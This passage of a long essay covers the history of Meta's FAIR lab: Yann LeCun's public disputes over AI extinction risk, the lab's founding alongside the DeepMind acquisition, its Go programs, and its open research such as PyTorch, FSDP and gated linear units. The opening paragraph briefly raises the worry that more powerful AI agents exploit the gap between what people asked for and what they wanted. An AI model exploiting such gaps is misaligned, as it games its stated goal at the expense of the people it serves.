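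Aircraft became safe because investigators studied the crashes, and each crash left everyone else alive to learn from it. In 2019, Bengio worried that learning from failures this way might stop working for AI. As agents become more powerful, they can more easily exploit the gap between what people asked for and what they wanted, and each failure does more damage, which leaves little time to react. Gradual progress helps only if a clear warning comes before an irreversible mistake. Hugging Face might prove to be such a warning.

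LeCun and Bengio debated AI risk on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, defended the proposition that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it.

The two opponents, Mitchell and LeCun, disagreed with each other. In von Wendt's summary, Mitchell thought superhuman AI was impossible in the foreseeable future. LeCun thought it was possible but that important elements were missing, and he expected people to make it docile. LeCun put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark took to be one in a hundred million; Tegmark's own estimate was over 10%. Von Wendt, who calls himself heavily biased towards Bengio's side, thought LeCun had come across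 as the reasonable man in the middle.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the proposition and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. An early count was 61% to 39%, but according to a commenter on von Wendt's post, the corrected result was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

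That win means little, because nobody knows how many people replied to the email and the change is small enough to be noise. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but more people may have done so, since switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. LeCun's side won under the event's rules, though nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with him.

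### Regulatory capture

LeCun attributes other people's warnings of extinction to corporate self-interest. In October 2023 he accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture, in a post quoted by Futurism. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), the catastrophe he feared was that "a small number of companies will control AI". In November 2025, when US senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm to Anthropic's report of a cyberattack that used AI, LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2025), and claimed that their aim was to limit open-source models.

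By 2026 LeCun was describing the stakes as political. Observer reported that he told a Paris conference in June that culture and democracy would be "in big trouble" if a handful of companies in Silicon Valley or China built everyone's AI assistants. De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that he worries more about regulatory capture than extinction. He also thinks warnings of extinction are themselves harmful. He told Axios that some high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

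A company's motive for a warning doesn't determine whether the warning is true. Commercial motives also don't explain the warnings from Bengio and Russell, who are academics and have no chatbot to protect. Meta had commercial interests of its own, since limits on open-weight models would have hurt it more than OpenAI. Bengio shares the fear of concentrated power. He wrote in 2019 that no person, company or AI should have too much power, and saw this as part of the same problem. LeCun might answer that rules written for a superintelligence nobody has built would harm small developers now. This is a good argument about timing, but its strength depends on his forecasts.

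LeCun's opinion of Amodei bears on whether fear really motivated the founders of the other labs. The Decoder quotes an earlier post in which LeCun called Amodei "a doomer" who nevertheless "keeps working on 'AGI'", and attributed this to either dishonesty or a superiority complex. In October 2026 he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded". He added that Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, and that Amodei was "totally into" Open Philanthropy however much he tried to distance himself from it. If Amodei is deluded, he believes what he says, so LeCun, Anthropic's most prominent critic, now accepts a good part of Habryka's history, in which sincere fear helped build the company.

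### Zuckerberg, Pesenti, Clegg and Pineau

Mark Zuckerberg took LeCun's side early. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in 2018 that Zuckerberg had invited Elon Musk to dinner in November 2014, with LeCun and others from Facebook, to persuade him that his fears about AI were mistaken. Musk was not persuaded. In July 2017, a few days after Musk told American state governors that AI threatened civilisation, Zuckerberg was asked about him during a live video and said that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

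Jérôme Pesenti, who managed Facebook's AI research from 2018, also criticized Musk. In May 2020 he tweeted that Musk had no idea what he was talking about, that there was "no such thing as AGI", and that nobody was anywhere near matching human intelligence. Someone could agree that human-level AI was far off and still be terrified of the eventual result.

Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who became Meta's president of global affairs, made a narrower argument when Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. He told the BBC that the warnings concerned models that didn't exist yet, and that the ones Meta was releasing were in many ways "quite stupid". Joelle Pineau, then head of FAIR, objected to how people were arguing about the risk. She told Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review in June 2023 that the discussion had become unhinged, and that once people give one outcome an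 infinite cost they can't discuss any other rationally. She is right that an infinite cost, at any probability above zero, outweighs everything else. But Russell's case doesn't need an infinite cost. A 0.1% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of eight million, so the disagreement is still about how likely the outcome is.

These statements came from managers and are weak evidence of what the several hundred researchers under them believed. LeCun told Manyika that his method at FAIR was to hire the best people, point them in a good direction and "get out of the way", which doesn't suggest that he demanded agreement about extinction. The response to a statement published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023 is better evidence. The statement, one sentence long, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed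 it. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Reuters that he had asked many Meta employees to sign, and the centre singled out Meta for its absence. Some of those employees may have agreed with the statement but kept quiet, because signing would have meant contradicting their chief scientist in public.

Machine-learning researchers in general were less dismissive of AI risk than LeCun. When AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 738 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2022, their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. FAIR's researchers published at the same conferences, but nobody seems to have surveyed them separately.

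### Human-level AI as an aim

FAIR's leaders were interested in machines as intelligent as people. In 2015 Zuckerberg told Fast Company that he wanted Facebook to do better than people at seeing, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. When FAIR turned five in 2018, LeCun, Pesenti and Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, said its purpose was to understand intelligence in order to create intelligent machines.

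LeCun has never doubted that machines could match human intelligence, and told Manyika there was "no question" that they would one day do so in every domain. He avoids the term AGI, but only because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, since a $30 gadget can beat people at chess. Pesenti said there was "no such thing as AGI", but he too ran a lab that was working towards human-level AI.

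So LeCun rejected the beliefs that human-level AI would be catastrophic and that scaling up language models would produce it. He accepted that people could build it, but didn't expect it soon. He expects it to give scientists a staff of research assistants cleverer than they are, and says "We will still be their boss". This supports the first premise of the argument from FAIR, since he plainly wasn't acting out of fear. But the lab isn't a clean test of whether frontier AI needed people who believed in AGI at all, because its founder believed in something close to it, by a different route and on a longer timetable.

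## Was the lab founded independently of DeepMind?

The argument from FAIR also depends on the lab having arisen independently of the labs whose founders feared AGI. At the time that meant DeepMind, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Facebook tried and failed to buy DeepMind in 2013, and that December it announced its own AI lab. If it founded the lab because the purchase failed, the independence premise is doubtful. But Facebook could have depended on DeepMind in several ways. Without DeepMind, it might have founded no AI lab, founded one later, or founded a smaller one under someone other than LeCun.

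### Hinton's company and Facebook's first AI team

Google led the competition for deep learning researchers. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto showed that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, recognised objects in photographs far better than older methods. They formed DNNresearch, a company with three people and no products, and auctioned it that December from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe during NIPS, the field's main annual conference. The journalist Cade Metz describes the sale in *Genius Makers* (2021), and a summary of the book by Aibrary lists the bidders as Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and DeepMind. Facebook did not bid, and DeepMind, which had little to offer except its own shares, soon dropped out. Google won at $44 million, nearly $15 million per person, and completed the purchase in March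 2013.

By September Facebook had a team of eight that had only recently started work, according to Salon's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013), a reprint from MIT Technology Review. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, wanted the team to improve the news feed, where simpler software already cut about 1,500 possible updates per user to between 30 and 60. The team would also do general research and publish it. The article presented Facebook as following Google and Microsoft, and noted that Baidu had just opened a lab in Silicon Valley. It didn't mention DeepMind, then little known outside the field.

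The same article helps explain why so many companies moved at once. Elliot Turner, who ran a company that rented out deep-learning software, said that a new technique for handling images or language used to improve results by a fraction of a percent, while deep learning was improving vision and speech by 30% or more. A company that sorted users' photographs and messages had good reason to want those gains, whatever its executives thought about the long-term future of AI.

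Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, a former student of LeCun's, joined Facebook at about this time from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. LeCun told The Daily Beast in December 2013 that Ranzato very quickly got good results on problems Facebook cared about, and that these impressed Zuckerberg, who decided that "maybe it was time to create a research lab". Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, a 2015 profile, starts a little earlier, with Zuckerberg, Schroepfer and other executives reviewing the company's first decade and asking what would keep it healthy for another ten or twenty years. Neither account mentions DeepMind. This is weaker evidence that the lab was founded independently than it looks, because LeCun was speaking while DeepMind was still negotiating its sale, and companies rarely discuss failed bids in a friendly profile.

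### The dinner and the oversight board

Facebook was also trying to buy an existing lab, DeepMind. According to *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, Hassabis quietly tested Zuckerberg over dinner. When Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI, Hassabis brought up other fashionable technologies, including virtual reality, and found him just as enthusiastic about those. Hassabis wanted an owner who thought AI mattered more than anything else, and he concluded that Zuckerberg didn't. There was some basis for this conclusion, as Facebook agreed in March 2014 to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets.

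DeepMind also asked for a board to oversee the use of its technology. Facebook's negotiator brushed the request aside, but Google agreed to it. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported on 26 January 2014 that Google was buying DeepMind for more than $500 million and would set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. The fears of DeepMind's founders therefore helped keep DeepMind from becoming part of Facebook.

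In both books, Hassabis gave up money by choosing Google, so price alone can't explain his choice. Facebook offered more than Google, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography. A podcast host quoted on Podcast Mentions says that, in Metz's telling, the founders would have made about twice as much from Facebook's offer. These claims differ slightly, since an offer can be generous to the founders without being generous to the other shareholders.

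Zuckerberg remembers Facebook's attempt to buy DeepMind as a negotiation. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg gives props to DeepMind's CEO* (August 2024) reported an interview in which he told South Park Commons, a technology community in San Francisco, that he had wanted to buy the company and that Hassabis did "a very good job of playing me off of Google". He did not mention a test or a board. Both versions can be true, because Hassabis could have used Facebook's bid to raise Google's without meaning to accept it. Both also flatter the person telling the story. In Zuckerberg's account he lost to a clever opponent, and in the account of Hassabis, whose memories are an important source for his biographer, he turned down a fortune on principle. The agreement to set up an ethics board has the best independent support, because the press reported it within days of the deal.

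### Hiring LeCun

LeCun gave the fullest account of his recruitment soon afterwards, in an interview with Ball for New York University's Center for Data Science, which he directed at the time. He said Facebook had called him and Yoshua Bengio for advice on getting into deep learning. It put LeCun in touch with Schroepfer and asked whether he would like to join. He declined because he was happy at the university, didn't want to leave New York, and wanted to keep working on robotics and computational neuroscience, which he couldn't do in industry. Facebook then asked him who else was good, and he gave it some names.

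Zuckerberg later phoned LeCun about creating a research lab, and LeCun repeated that he wasn't leaving the university or the city. They spoke again when LeCun visited Facebook on a trip to California. By then, he said, it was clear that Zuckerberg wanted an advanced lab with "very, very ambitious goals", and Facebook had accepted his conditions. He would keep his students and some teaching, give up directing the data science centre, and run the lab from an office up the street from the university.

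Popular Science quotes LeCun as saying that Zuckerberg had offered him "carte blanche" to build the best AI research lab in the world. LeCun asked for ambitious long-term goals, freedom for the researchers and open publication of their work. After leaving Meta, he told the Financial Times that "Money was clearly not going to be a problem", as quoted in Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*.

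Facebook announced the lab at the next NIPS conference, again at Lake Tahoe. Zuckerberg's attendance was unusual enough that the machine-learning researcher Mikio Braun (2013) wrote about it in *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS*, using reports from social media. Braun heard that Zuckerberg had joined a panel at the deep-learning workshop and that Facebook broke the news about LeCun at a party. The Conversation described a small reception for leading researchers on the night before the public announcement, so the guests probably heard first. The public announcement came on Monday 9 December. LeCun posted the news on his own Facebook page, and *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (Lever, 2013) quoted Schroepfer's welcome. LeCun was to start on 1 January, according to *Facebook and NYU to Open Artificial Intelligence Lab* (Daily Research News Online, 2013).

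DeepMind was at the same workshop, presenting a program that had learned to play several Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. The program processed the screen with a convolutional network, LeCun's design. LeCun was probably thinking of this work when he told Ball that computers had taught themselves to play simple video games as well as people. He suggested that similar methods could choose stories for the news feed, with a click on "Like" as the reward.

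### What came first

In the transcript published with Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy DeepMind* (2024), Zuckerberg says that DeepMind went to Google, "So we kind of did it ourselves". The dates don't quite fit this short version, because Facebook announced its lab seven weeks before news of Google's purchase came out.

LeCun's recruiting also helped bring about Google's purchase of DeepMind. He offered a job to Koray Kavukcuoglu, another of his former doctoral students and by then an important researcher at DeepMind. In Mallaby's account, the offer hastened DeepMind's sale to Google. DeepMind had at least 50 people and more than $50 million in funding, according to a source quoted in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*. A buyer would be paying mostly for the people, so a rival with Facebook's money could reduce the company's value by hiring a few of them. Google's wealth removed that danger.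 The sale can't have caused the creation of Facebook's lab, which was already hiring.

Hassabis may still have refused Zuckerberg earlier in the autumn, and Zuckerberg may have pursued LeCun seriously only after that, since it is uncertain whether the dinner came before LeCun's acceptance. The Information's sources, whom ETCentric also quotes, said only that Facebook had been in "serious acquisition talks" late in 2013 and that it was unclear why they failed. LeCun tells the events in order but gives no dates. He starts with a company asking how to get into deep learning, which sounds like Facebook before the September team existed, or at least before Ranzato had shown what he could do. Most likely, Facebook was talking to LeCun and DeepMind over the same few months and would gladly have had both.

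Facebook's announced plan for teams in Menlo Park, New York and London is another small clue. The Conversation explained the choice of New York, where LeCun and his colleague Rob Fergus lived, but said the details of the London lab were unclear. When Popular Science described FAIR in 2015, its European office was in Paris. DeepMind was based in London, and Facebook may have hoped to hire people there from the company it had failed to buy. It may also have just wanted a European office and changed its mind about the city.

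### Facebook without DeepMind

If Hassabis had said yes to Zuckerberg, Facebook would have owned a London lab with a risk-motivated founder, Shane Legg, and LeCun might have stayed at his university. But Hassabis said no, which left Facebook roughly where it would have been if DeepMind had never existed.

Facebook would almost certainly have had a lab without DeepMind. It already had an AI team, and Ranzato's results had interested Zuckerberg in doing more. The Conversation interpreted the December announcement as his response to Google's purchase of Hinton's company, and DeepMind had been only a minor bidder for the company. The pressure from Google didn't come from people who feared AGI, either. Jeff Dean, Andrew Ng and Greg Corrado had started Google Brain in 2011, and Ng later compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Microsoft and Baidu were also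 investing in deep learning, and it is hard to imagine Facebook being the only one to stay out.

DeepMind's effect on the timing is less certain, but it was likely small. Talking to Hassabis may have made Zuckerberg more impatient to start a lab, or the prospect of buying DeepMind may have slowed him down by making a new lab less urgent. If DeepMind did speed up the founding, it was likely by a few months. NIPS was a natural place to announce the lab because the people Facebook wanted to hire were all there, and if the company had missed the 2013 conference, it could have made the announcement at the next one in December 2014. A year's delay would have affected Facebook's ability to compete for staff, but it would have made little difference to a language model that FAIR didn't build until years later.

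The bid for DeepMind shows that Zuckerberg was willing to spend far more on AI than a team of eight would cost. If Facebook did offer more than Google, it offered more than $500 million. The lab's early growth doesn't support very well the argument that DeepMind taught him what a serious lab costs, and that LeCun's free hand came from money already set aside for Hassabis. Popular Science counted about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers in 2015, and MIT Technology Review reported 50 researchers, with plans for 100. Even at a million dollars a year for each of 45 people, $500 million would have paid for eleven years. So FAIR cost much less at first than the company Facebook had tried to buy, about what one would expect from hiring professors and their former students.

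The choice of LeCun depended even less on DeepMind. Facebook wanted someone to lead deep learning research and had already called LeCun and Bengio for advice. Hinton had gone to Google, and Bengio was committed to Montreal. Ranzato, who had impressed Zuckerberg, was LeCun's former student. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Facebook ended up with "all these academic folks" because it hadn't got a closed lab, and that its preference for open-source work came from them. By his account, LeCun's lab was a consequence of DeepMind's refusal, but with no DeepMind to bid for, he would have been even more likely to start with the academics.

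DeepMind might have supplied the lab's ambition, though this is harder to trace. The September team was supposed to improve the news feed, and by December Zuckerberg wanted the best AI lab in the world. He had met Hassabis around that time, and Hassabis was good at making people take general intelligence seriously. But LeCun hardly needed persuading. He had been interested in intelligent machines since seeing *2001: A Space Odyssey* at nine.

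The lab's founding was therefore fairly independent of DeepMind. But the premise of independence also covers the lab's later work, where DeepMind's influence is easier to see.

### Two Go programs

Go was an obvious test for a lab interested in planning. A computer can look far ahead by brute force in chess, but not in Go, because each position offers too many legal moves. In November 2015 Schroepfer announced that FAIR was training computers to "predict, and plan", among other things (*New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2015). The same month Yuandong Tian, a researcher at the lab, and Yan Zhu published a paper on a Go program called Darkforest.

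Darkforest used a convolutional network, trained on records of past games, to predict good moves from a position. Tian and Zhu built on two earlier papers that had shown this could work, one from DeepMind and Google and the other from the University of Edinburgh. Their main change was to train the network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Without search, it played like a strong amateur. With search added, it improved by about two amateur grades and came third in an online tournament for Go programs in January 2016.

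Later that month Zuckerberg posted that his researchers were getting close to winning at Go. Almost immediately, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. FAIR had worked on the same problem at the same time, using some of the same ideas, but finished far behind.

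FAIR's next attempt was an open copy. In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned without any human games. For each position, the AlphaZero network gives a probability p to every legal move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then looks ahead from the position, guided by the network, and arrives at its own, usually better, probabilities π. The program plays itself to the end of the game and records the actual result z. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, training reduces the error

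(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where the sum runs over the legal moves. The first part teaches the network to judge positions, and the second teaches it to choose the moves that the search chose. A better network then makes the search better, and the cycle repeats.

DeepMind published the method but not the code or the trained network. In May 2018 FAIR released ELF OpenGo, a reproduction of AlphaZero that anyone could download. Tian and his colleagues trained the final version on about 20 million games of self-play, using 2,000 GPUs for nine days, and it won all 20 of its games against four leading South Korean professionals. They also used it to study how the method learns, which outsiders hadn't been able to do with DeepMind's program.

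Just over two years after AlphaGo beat Lee, FAIR had its own program that could beat top professionals. It could not have built that program, ELF OpenGo, without DeepMind's method. FAIR could probably have built Darkforest without DeepMind, since the Edinburgh paper suggested the same approach.

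## What the lab's open research contributed to large language models

FAIR could build ELF OpenGo because DeepMind had published its method. FAIR also published its own research, usually with the code, and its rivals OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all used some of it to build language models.

### Why FAIR published almost everything

LeCun's main reason for openness was recruitment. He told an audience in London that publishing at FAIR was "a requirement", because a scientist's career depends on influencing other scientists. Companies that forbid researchers to discuss their work, he said, "basically ruin their career". Shead, in *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds*, contrasted FAIR with Apple, whose staff could attend conferences but couldn't give talks about their own projects. Apple still hired Russ Salakhutdinov, a well-known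 professor at Carnegie Mellon, so secrecy didn't prevent it from recruiting prominent researchers. It probably did make recruiting harder, since Salakhutdinov announced in December 2016 that Apple would start publishing.

LeCun may have taken openness for granted at first. When he described his terms to the NYU Center for Data Science soon after his appointment, he didn't mention publication. By 2015 he was presenting openness as a principle. He told Popular Science that the Hollywood idea of an isolated inventor in Alaska having a working AI when nobody else was close was "completely impossible".

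LeCun made a business case for open research in The Next Web's *How Facebook's Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020). He argued that Facebook gained more from speeding up the whole field than from keeping secrets, because it didn't yet have the science for the products it wanted and any lead over Google was "never more than a few months". He also argued that the company could share FAIR's methods because rivals would struggle to use them in ways that competed directly with Facebook.

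Publishing its research openly made sense for Facebook, which earned its money from advertising on a social network. A rival that copied FAIR's face recognition still wouldn't have Facebook's users. The case for openness became weaker once language models were products themselves, because a company that sells a chatbot can put a better training method straight into its product.

Openness wasn't always enough to attract staff. FAIR had planned to open its first European lab in London, where DeepMind was, but LeCun told The Next Web that London was "a more difficult turf to enter". FAIR chose Paris instead because continental Europe had almost no ambitious AI labs to compete with.

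Meta tightened its publication policy in 2025. According to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*, FAIR's papers now had to go through an additional review, and the company wanted the lab to spend more time on products and less on sharing work that could help competitors. LeCun wondered aloud to colleagues that September whether he should quit. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* says he was also reacting to the appointment of Shengjia Zhao, previously at OpenAI, as chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Heise's *FAIR* reported that a Meta spokesperson denied the company had stopped anyone from publishing. Both accounts can be true, since a review can slow papers down without blocking them.

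### Judging a contribution

To judge what FAIR's published work did for frontier AI, it helps to ask whether leading models use it and how soon someone else would have produced an equivalent. If a rival published nearly the same idea in the same month, FAIR's version probably changed very little, however many people use it now. But this holds only if the rival would have produced its version without FAIR's example.

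### PyTorch

Training a neural network requires the slope of the error with respect to every parameter, meaning how much the error changes when that parameter changes slightly. Nobody could work out billions of slopes by hand. Libraries such as PyTorch calculate them by automatic differentiation, which a model with a single parameter is enough to show:

```
w = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)
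p = w * 3
loss = (p - 10) ** 2
loss.backward()
print(w.grad)    # tensor(-24.)
```

The parameter w starts at 2. For an input of 3 the model predicts 6, but the right answer is 10, so the squared error is 16. While Python runs the second and third lines, PyTorch does the arithmetic and records each operation (multiply by 3, subtract 10, square) in a computation graph. The fourth line goes through the graph backwards and multiplies the slopes of the operations together. The slope is 2 × (−4) = −8 for squaring, 1 for subtraction and 3 for multiplication, which gives −24. The minus sign means a larger w would reduce the error. If the training program raises w by a hundredth of 24, to 2.24, the prediction becomes 6.72 and the squared error falls to about 10.8.

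Most earlier libraries, including the original version of Google's TensorFlow, made the programmer describe the whole computation graph first and then handed it to a separate engine. Mistakes were hard to find because the Python code ran before any numbers had been computed. PyTorch builds the graph as the code runs, so a programmer can print any intermediate value, and the graph can differ from one example to the next. A loop over the words in a sentence produces nine steps for a nine-word sentence and four for a four-word sentence. According to *Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning* (2020), PyTorch tends to feel more intuitive than TensorFlow to people used to ordinary programming languages.

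Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, credit two libraries older than FAIR's, Chainer and DyNet, with pioneering this style, and say their own advance was to make it fast. Python is a slow language, but in PyTorch it mostly queues up work that the GPU carries out in the background. When they timed an image-recognition network, the GPU took about three times as long to do the work as Python took to queue it, so Python wasn't slowing the GPU down. They compared six libraries on six models, and PyTorch was always within 17% of the fastest. On a translation model it processed 61% more tokens per second than TensorFlow. The developers ran these tests themselves, on a single GPU.

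PyTorch wasn't entirely FAIR's work, either. Nine of the paper's 21 authors listed FAIR as their employer and two more listed Facebook, while Adam Paszke was at the University of Warsaw. The library descended from Torch, a project begun at a Swiss institute in 2002. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the former student whom LeCun later tried to hire away from DeepMind, helped write Torch's 2011 version. In 2015 LeCun told Popular Science that Facebook was improving Torch with researchers at Twitter and DeepMind.

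PyTorch came out in January 2017 and spread quickly among researchers. TensorFlow was still ahead at NeurIPS 2018, but a year later 166 papers there used PyTorch and 74 used TensorFlow, according to Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow's Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*.

On 30 January 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it would standardise on PyTorch. It said the switch had cut the time needed to try out a research idea in generative modelling "from weeks to days". The announcement is the best evidence that FAIR sped up a rival's language models, since OpenAI introduced GPT-3 four months later. But OpenAI published no measurements, and its teams had been using several libraries, so part of the gain may have come from agreeing on one.

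In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch over to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also on the board. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team still build on the library. A frontier lab can do without it, as Google does by training its Gemini models with JAX, its own library. Anthropic listed both PyTorch and JAX among the software behind Claude 3.

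It's harder to say what researchers would have used instead of PyTorch. Google gave TensorFlow a build-as-you-run mode in late 2017 and made it the default in 2019, but by then Google was responding partly to PyTorch's popularity. JAX, which appeared in late 2018, is a better substitute because it grew out of Autograd, an older academic package. Chainer was already available, and in the PyTorch team's tests it ran at half PyTorch's speed on one image model and slightly faster than PyTorch on another. Without FAIR, researchers would probably have spent a year or two longer with less convenient tools, and some experiments would have come later, but this is unlikely to have held up large language models for long.

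### Splitting a model across many GPUs

Large models don't fit on one GPU. PyTorch's original method for training on several GPUs, distributed data parallel, gives each one a full copy of the model and a different batch of text, then averages the gradients. Each GPU has to store the parameters, the gradients and the training algorithm's running averages, which commonly take four numbers of four bytes each, or 16 bytes, per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 1,120 gigabytes on every GPU, and an Nvidia A100 holds at most 80.

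Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) divides all of this among the GPUs. With eight GPUs the share is 140 gigabytes each, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is still too much for an A100, so one would use more of them. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *PyTorch FSDP*, explain the steps:

1. Before calculating a group of layers, each GPU collects the missing parameters for that group from the others.
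2. It runs its own batch of text through the layers and discards the borrowed parameters.
3. On the way back from the error, it collects the parameters again and calculates the slopes.
4. The GPUs add up their slopes, and each one keeps only the part for its own share of the model.

Each GPU therefore needs enough memory for its share of the model plus the largest group of layers. But the GPUs exchange about 1.5 times as much data as they would if each held a full copy.

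Microsoft researchers first described the technique behind FSDP in 2019, under the name ZeRO, and released it in February 2020 in a library called DeepSpeed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ZeRO motivated FSDP's design. FSDP became part of PyTorch with version 1.11 in 2022, and PyTorch's announcement says it borrowed heavily from FairScale, an earlier Facebook library. FSDP's advantage was that people already using PyTorch didn't need a second system.

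FSDP alone isn't enough for the largest training runs. According to *TorchTitan* (2024), it is often sufficient up to about 512 GPUs, after which the time GPUs spend exchanging data limits efficiency. Developers then split individual matrix multiplications across GPUs, and at still larger scales they also give different layers to different GPUs. Nvidia and Google had developed widely used versions of both techniques by 2019, and FAIR itself combined FSDP with Nvidia's software to train OPT-175B. FSDP is still used in a rewritten form. According to the Ohio Supercomputer Center's *HOWTO*, recent versions of PyTorch have deprecated the original. But frontier labs could have trained the same models without FSDP on almost the same schedule.

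### Gated linear units

FAIR's most widespread contribution to the models themselves is probably a small formula. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, wanted a language model that could process all the words of a passage at once. The best models of the time read one word after another, which wasted much of a GPU's capacity. They used convolutions, which calculate each output from a few neighbouring words, and defined each layer as

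h(X) = (X∗W + b) ⊗ σ(X∗V + c)

Here X holds the numbers that represent the words, ∗ is the convolution, and W, V, b and c are parameters. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊗ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each number on the left therefore passes through nearly unchanged where σ is near 1 and shrinks to nearly 0 where σ is near 0. The network learns from the text which numbers to let through.

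The left-hand side has no squeezing function, which helps with training. The training software works backwards from the error and multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so the product of many small slopes quickly shrinks to almost nothing. DeepMind researchers had developed a similar gate for images in parallel, but theirs also squeezed the left-hand side, with a function called tanh. If both sides receive the value 2, the slope is about 1.09 for FAIR's version and 0.16 for DeepMind's. Over ten layers, slopes of 0.16 multiply to roughly a hundred-millionth. Shortcuts in real networks soften this effect, but FAIR's version still trained faster and reached better results when Dauphin and colleagues compared the two.

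They measured quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the average error per word. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words. On a standard collection of news text, their model reached 38.1 on one GPU, against 39.8 for a comparable word-by-word model. Their largest model reached 31.9 after two weeks on 8 GPUs. The best word-by-word model in the comparison did slightly better, at 30.6, but took three weeks on 32 GPUs, six times as much GPU time.

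The convolutional model didn't last, but the gate did. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put it into the transformer. He was then at Google, and is the same Noam Shazeer who pressed the company to release a chatbot. A transformer alternates between layers that exchange information among tokens and layers that process each token separately, and he put the gate into the layers that process tokens separately. His variant SwiGLU calculates

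(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

where x represents one token, W, V and W₂ are matrices of parameters, and Swish(z) is z × σ(z). To keep the comparison fair, he made these layers a third narrower, since they have three matrices instead of two. After 524,288 training steps the ordinary transformer's average error was 1.677. FAIR's original gate brought it down to 1.663 and SwiGLU to 1.636, so about a third of the gain came from the gate as FAIR had published it. Shazeer couldn't explain the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence".

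Later work supports his result. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), SwiGLU again beat the ordinary transformer, with a final error of 1.806 against 1.865. Lyu, Xu and colleagues offer an explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). They show that gating in a simplified two-layer network makes the error shrink at more even rates in different directions, so the slowest directions delay training less. They found that gated networks learn faster but don't generalise noticeably better at the same training error.

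Lyu and colleagues call SwiGLU the default choice in modern language models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) confirms that Alibaba's Qwen3 uses it, and that Google's Gemma models use a version with another function, GELU, in the gate. GELU comes from a 2016 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. Hendrycks later organised the statement on extinction risk that Meta's leaders didn't sign.

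Other researchers would probably have found something similar. Gates had been common in word-by-word models since 1997, and DeepMind had its own version. Shazeer also tested a gate with no squeezing function, which he traced to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton, and it beat FAIR's. But he started from FAIR's formula, and without it he might have tried such gates later or not at all. Models would then have been modestly less efficient, which the other labs could have made up for with a slightly larger training run.

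### Memory networks and convolutional translation

In October 2014 Jason Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes at FAIR published memory networks, which store a text as separate entries and look up the relevant ones to answer a question. They demonstrated them on a short summary of *The Lord of the Rings*. To answer "Where is the ring?", for example, the network might first find "Bilbo took the ring", the stored sentence that best matches the question. It then searches again, using both the question and that sentence, and finds "Bilbo went back to the Shire".

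A 2015 version, by Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, replaced the choice of a single sentence with a weighted average. The network turns the question into a list of numbers u and each stored sentence i into a list mᵢ, then gives the sentence the weight

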